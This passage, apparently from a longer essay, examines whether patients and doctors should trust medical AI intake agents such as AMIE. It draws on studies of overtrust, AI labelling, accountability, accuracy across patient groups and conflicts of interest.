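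The agent can also collect less. Sorin and Klang argue that an intake conversation need only gather what the next clinical decision requires. A service that already has the patient's medication list can simply ask what has changed. They would also let patients decline to describe a concern to the agent, with a note in the summary that there is something else to discuss with the clinician. This protects privacy because a detail the patient never typed cannot leak from the transcript. But the agent cannot judge the urgency of a concern it has not heard, so it should still ask whether the problem is new, severe or getting worse.

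## Whether patients and doctors should trust the agent

A clinic could keep every transcript private and still use an agent whose advice nobody should rely on. Researchers can use a questionnaire to measure trust, meaning whether people rely on a system. To judge trustworthiness, meaning whether the system deserves that reliance, they have to check what the agent got right, what it missed and how the people who run it behave. A rise in trust is not evidence of trustworthiness, because a friendlier tone could raise trust without improving the agent's diagnoses.

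### Nine people who follow wrong advice

Suppose an agent advises 100 patients and is right for 90 of them. If nine in ten patients follow its advice, whether or not it is right, 81 follow right advice and nine follow wrong advice. If the clinic then persuades everyone to follow the agent, without making it any more trustworthy, those numbers rise to 90 and ten. The extra trust helps nine patients and harms one. That may be worthwhile if the agent's mistakes are minor, but not if they include telling a man with angina to wait two weeks.

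More trust leads more people to follow wrong advice unless patients can tell good advice from bad. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) measured how well ASHAs, community health workers in India, could tell the difference. In scenarios with little ambiguity, they followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. At those rates, if an agent were right for 90 of 100 patients, about 76 people would follow right advice and about six would follow wrong advice.

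The health workers did much better with a version of the chatbot whose interface slowed them down. They followed 90.5% of its correct answers and only 9.1% of its incorrect ones, or 81 people following right advice and one following wrong advice. The size of this improvement is uncertain because 9.1% is probably one answer out of 11, and it may differ for patients, who don't have the health workers' training. But the study was right to measure the two rates separately, since a single average for trust would have hidden the difference between them.

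### Attitudes at the Boston clinic

In the Boston study of AMIE, patients rated their agreement with statements such as "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous" before the chat, after it, and after seeing their clinician. Brodeur and colleagues report that attitudes improved after the chat (p < 0.001) and stayed about the same after the visit. Patients saw AI as more useful and had fewer concerns about it.

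The p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the change, but it does not measure its size. AMIE may also not have caused all of the change. Patients filled in the second survey only after talking to the supervising doctor, and a helpful doctor could have made them feel better about the software.

The statements were also mostly about AI in general, and none asked whether AMIE had been right about the patient's illness. AMIE's first diagnosis was wrong in 43 of the 98 cases. A more informative analysis would compare how attitudes changed among those 43 patients and among the other 55. If both groups became equally positive, their trust would have depended little on AMIE's accuracy.

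Patients were less positive about AMIE's confidentiality and honesty than about its politeness or listening. Fewer than half agreed with each of the statements "This chatbot will keep information about me confidential" and "This chatbot is honest and trustworthy". Under 10% gave an unfavourable answer, so many were neutral or felt unable to judge, which seems sensible because they had no way to check. Most patients said they would be happy to use AMIE again, which suggests that people will use a system without being sure that they can trust it.

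These trust ratings were consistently lower than those patient actors gave in earlier AMIE studies. One likely reason is that actors reveal invented medical histories, so a leak would not harm them.

The researchers also interviewed 20 patients. Many were sceptical at first but came to praise AMIE's detailed questions and plain language. Some still worried about the privacy of their data and about how AMIE would handle complex or high-risk problems, and they wanted clearer information about both. Because 16 of the 20 were women and about three were Black, the interviews don't reliably show how common these concerns are.

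Clinicians were asked a simpler question, whether they trusted the information from the AMIE conversation. In the 44 surveys completed by clinicians who had looked at the material, they agreed in 28 (64%), were neutral in 14, disagreed in one and gave no answer in one. Clinicians are better placed than patients to judge the information because they can question and examine the patient themselves. But if doctors trusted AMIE's bad summaries as much as its good ones, their trust would be no safer than a patient's, and the overall figure of 64% does not show whether they did.

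Brodeur and colleagues doubt that seeing the model's reasoning would help doctors judge its answers, since AMIE's confidence rose during the interview whether its diagnosis was right or wrong. They withheld the reasoning from the clinicians, mainly because it was too long to read before a visit, so the study did not test this directly.

### Whether laypeople can recognise bad advice

Patients usually ask for medical advice because they don't know the answer, which makes the advice hard to check. *What's the Difference?* (2026) argues that laypeople cannot easily weigh competing diagnoses or judge how reliable an AI's answer is in their own case, so they are more easily swayed by its suggestions. The Oxford trial supports this. When participants chose from the conditions the chatbots suggested, they were hardly more accurate than if they had picked at random.

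In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested the question with GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. They took 150 medical questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as highly accurate. The researchers then showed laypeople a mix of doctors' answers, more accurate AI answers and less accurate AI answers.

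In the first experiment, 98 people guessed who had written each answer. They were right about half the time, as expected by chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the second, 96 other people rated the answers without knowing the source.

| Laypeople's average ratings | Doctors' answers | More accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
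| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (out of 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the more accurate AI answers only slightly higher. If an agent was right for 90 of 100 patients, and patients followed every answer they judged valid, about 86 would follow right advice and nearly nine would follow wrong advice. These numbers are almost the same as in the example where patients could not tell the difference at all.

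One weakness of the comparison is that "less accurate" answers were not necessarily wrong. An answer went into that group if three physicians marked its accuracy as "maybe" and the fourth marked it as accurate. Some of these answers were probably only vague, so participants were not always mistaken to rate them almost as highly as the others. The experiment therefore does not fully support the abstract's claim that people would follow "potentially harmful" advice. Participants were also imagining somebody else's problem, and they read a single answer instead of holding a conversation.

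AI may have received higher ratings partly because its answers were better written. Participants found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors', some of which were hastily typed and full of errors. Clear writing is valuable, but it doesn't show that the advice is correct.

Newer studies suggest that the problem has persisted since GPT-3, though they do not repeat the same experiment. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined people's use of chatbots for general information searches. People who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right. They gave less accurate answers when it was wrong (p = 0.028). People more familiar with chatbots also did worse when the chatbot was wrong, so experience alone may not protect users. The researchers did not assign people to different levels of trust, so other differences between trusting and sceptical users could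 explain some of the result.

By contrast, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that participants were much more willing to reuse a chatbot that had answered correctly than one that had not, with average scores of 3.58 and 1.76. This gap is far larger than the one Shekar and colleagues found. However, the study was testing indicators of how factual an answer is, so its participants may have had help that patients do not normally get. If so, the result supports developing such indicators but does not show that patients can judge a chatbot's answers without them.

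### What the label "AI" changes

Trust also depends on who people think wrote the advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people scenarios in which a patient received medical advice. The advice was identical, but the researchers attributed it to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor working with AI. People rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when they were told AI was involved, and were less willing to follow it.

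The lower ratings for a doctor working with AI matter to clinics because AMIE and PreA are meant to support roughly that arrangement. But in the PreA trial, patients who used the chatbot rated their doctors as more attentive. The results may differ because people reading about an imaginary patient react to the AI label, while real patients can see that the doctor already knows their history.

Shekar and colleagues found weaker effects when they assigned labels at random. People trusted the more accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the same label did not significantly change their trust in the less accurate ones. The ratings that Shekar and colleagues collected without labels are compatible with the results from Reis and colleagues, because people may like AI answers when they don't know the source and rate them lower when they do.

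Physicians may have a similar bias. Six physicians who did not know the source of the answers found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' and GPT-3's. Three other physicians, who did know, rated GPT-3's answers as much less accurate. Some of the gap could come from the second group marking more strictly, but the result supports hiding the source from raters, as studies such as Boston's do.

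In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment from 2026, people found advice modestly more credible when it was labelled as coming from a licensed nurse than from either of two AI sources. They relied more on whether the advice seemed intuitive than on the label, particularly when the risk was high.

This could be dangerous for someone like the man with indigestion. Advice to take antacids and avoid heavy meals fits what he already believes, while advice to have his heart checked today does not. He may therefore trust the agent most when it is wrong. Telling him that the advice comes from AI would not solve this, since he might become more sceptical of both kinds of advice.

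People can also notice a label without acting on it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested AI-written arguments about political policies. Nearly 95% of people who saw an AI label believed it, but the label did not significantly change how much the arguments shifted their views. The result may differ for health advice, especially when following it means taking time off work or paying for a visit. Patients still have a right to know that they are talking to software, but a clinic should not rely on the label to make them careful.

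Most respondents to public surveys have not used the kind of AI they are asked about. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults how they would feel if their own healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable. Pew ran the survey only weeks after ChatGPT's release and asked about doctors using AI, so the result is poor evidence of whether people would now describe their symptoms to a chatbot. People may also use AI despite saying it would make them uncomfortable. By 2025, 24% of the Boston participants had asked a chatbot about their own health, although people who volunteer for a chatbot study are probably keener on chatbots than most.

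### Why patients like an agent

Patients give some good reasons for trusting a chatbot. Brodeur and colleagues describe interviews by Moore and colleagues (2025) with patients who had used a chatbot connected to their health system's records. Some, particularly those from groups that have historically distrusted the health system, said they trusted it more because it was convenient and did not judge them. In a related study, patients were especially drawn to a chatbot for administrative or sensitive tasks. If patients are franker when they don't feel judged, their doctors get a more accurate history. But a patient who feels safe from judgement may still get bad advice, and relatives in the dementia study withheld information from the agent that they later gave the specialist.

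*Beyond the Waiting Room* (Li, Gross and colleagues, 2024), the Toronto study that compared GPT-4 with medical professionals posing as a chatbot, reports that the 33 patients received both equally well. Yet GPT-4 had followed up on far fewer unsatisfactory answers. Patients did find the professionals' questions more relevant and thorough, but they were more critical of GPT-4's tone than of its questions. It sometimes expressed so much sympathy that it seemed insincere or even offensive. A developer who relied on patients' reactions might therefore improve the tone before adding the missing follow-up questions.

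Trying to win patients' trust can make a chatbot's advice worse. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) showed people in urban India transcripts of medical chatbots. Participants often expected a consultation to end in treatment and judged a chatbot by whether it talked like their own doctor. One dismissed a recommendation to rest, saying, "We can take rest by ourselves." Another wrongly thought antibiotics would help against a virus. Preferences varied with education. A chatbot designed to win these participants' trust could easily end up recommending needless medicines, as ERNIE Bot already did.

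### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A clinic that knows its agent is right for 90% of patients still doesn't know who will be held responsible when it is wrong about the other 10%. Suppose the agent never asks a man whether his indigestion comes on when he climbs stairs, and he has a heart attack. The developer can blame the clinic for choosing the agent, the clinic can blame the doctor for relying on the agent's summary, and the doctor can blame the summary for not mentioning exertion. With a consumer app, there may be no doctor involved.

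Naming a responsible doctor in advance helps only if the doctor has time to do the job. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan Health. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. This duty is much clearer than that of the Boston clinicians, and some of them saw the patient without having had a chance to look at AMIE's material. Accountability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The doctors who supervised g-AMIE were responsible for its diagnoses but made more of them worse than better.

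Patients in Boston could decline AMIE without losing care because the clinic's usual appointments continued. This becomes harder to promise once a clinic reorganises its work around the agent. In the PreA trial, patients who used the chatbot spent about 1.3 minutes less with the doctor. If a hospital shortened every appointment to match, a patient who refused the chatbot would still receive care, but would have less time with the doctor and arrive without a history. Patients have a real choice only if they can give the history another way, such as to a nurse or on a paper form, and the doctor has enough time to use it.

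**Languages and groups.** An agent can also have high overall accuracy but do poorly for a minority of patients. If it is right for 95% of 80 fluent English speakers and 70% of 20 other patients, it is right for 90 of the 100. But it gives wrong advice to 5% of the fluent speakers and 30% of the others, so patients in the smaller group are six times as likely to get wrong advice. Advertising 90% accuracy to everyone would encourage the smaller group to trust the agent too much.

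The studies of real patients offer little reassurance that chatbots work equally well for different groups. Both the Toronto and Boston studies required English. In Toronto, only about 13% of patients per shift took part, and the most common reason for not taking part was feeling too ill. About 25 of the 98 Boston patients were Black. With a group that small, an accuracy of 56% would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 37% to 75%, so even a large difference between groups could go undetected. If people who distrust doctors are the most willing to confide in a chatbot, researchers need to know how well it works for them.

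Alphabet funded the Boston study of its own chatbot, AMIE, and its employees wrote the paper with doctors from the hospital and elsewhere. The eight specialists who scored AMIE's conversations and compared its plans with the clinicians' were also co-authors. So were the doctors who decided whether AMIE's list of possible diagnoses matched the final diagnosis, and they could see that the list was AMIE's. Some of the specialists had also supervised chats, though none rated the quality of a chat they had supervised.

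The results may still be right. The researchers registered the study in advance, hid the source of the plans from the specialists, and published several results that favoured the clinicians. But deciding whether a match is "very close" takes judgement, and people who have spent months on a project may score generously without noticing. The simplest remedy would be for outside doctors to repeat the scoring. In a stronger test, an independent hospital would choose the patients and measures and publish whatever it found. The Mount Sinai researchers could test ChatGPT Health without OpenAI's involvement because it was a consumer product, but AMIE's prompts and code have not been released.

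### Trust in human clinicians

A defender of these agents could reply that patients also trust doctors more than their record justifies. Few patients know how often their doctor is wrong, and a warm manner can lead them to trust a bad doctor as easily as a bad chatbot. A doctor's confidence, like AMIE's, is also a poor guide to accuracy. Shekar and colleagues' results support the defender's point. Laypeople judged 81% of the doctors' answers valid, but physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source did not find the doctors' answers significantly more accurate than GPT-3's.

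This answers anyone who wants an agent to be perfect before a clinic uses it, but it is less convincing as a reason to trust the agent now. Short replies on a website are not typical of doctors' work, and patients' trust in doctors does not depend only on impressions. A doctor has passed supervised training, can lose their licence and can be sued. These safeguards miss many errors, but they give patients some reason to trust a doctor without checking the advice. A new agent has few equivalent safeguards. Brodeur and colleagues cite research suggesting that patients' trust in medical AI comes partly from their relationships with human providers, so patients may trust a clinic's agent because they trust the clinic's staff, before there is evidence that the agent is reliable.

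If an agent rarely asks about exertion, it puts patients at risk in every clinic that uses it, whereas a doctor with the same habit puts only their own patients at risk. However, researchers can give an agent the same case a thousand times and measure how often it omits the question, which would be impractical with a doctor. Once they find the fault, the developer can correct it everywhere at once, though the corrected version needs retesting.

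A clinic could check its doctors and its agent in the same way. It could take a random sample of histories from each and have outside reviewers question those patients again about a short list of urgent symptoms. The clinic would then know how often each had missed an urgent symptom, and could tell patients these rates before asking them to choose between a doctor and the agent.
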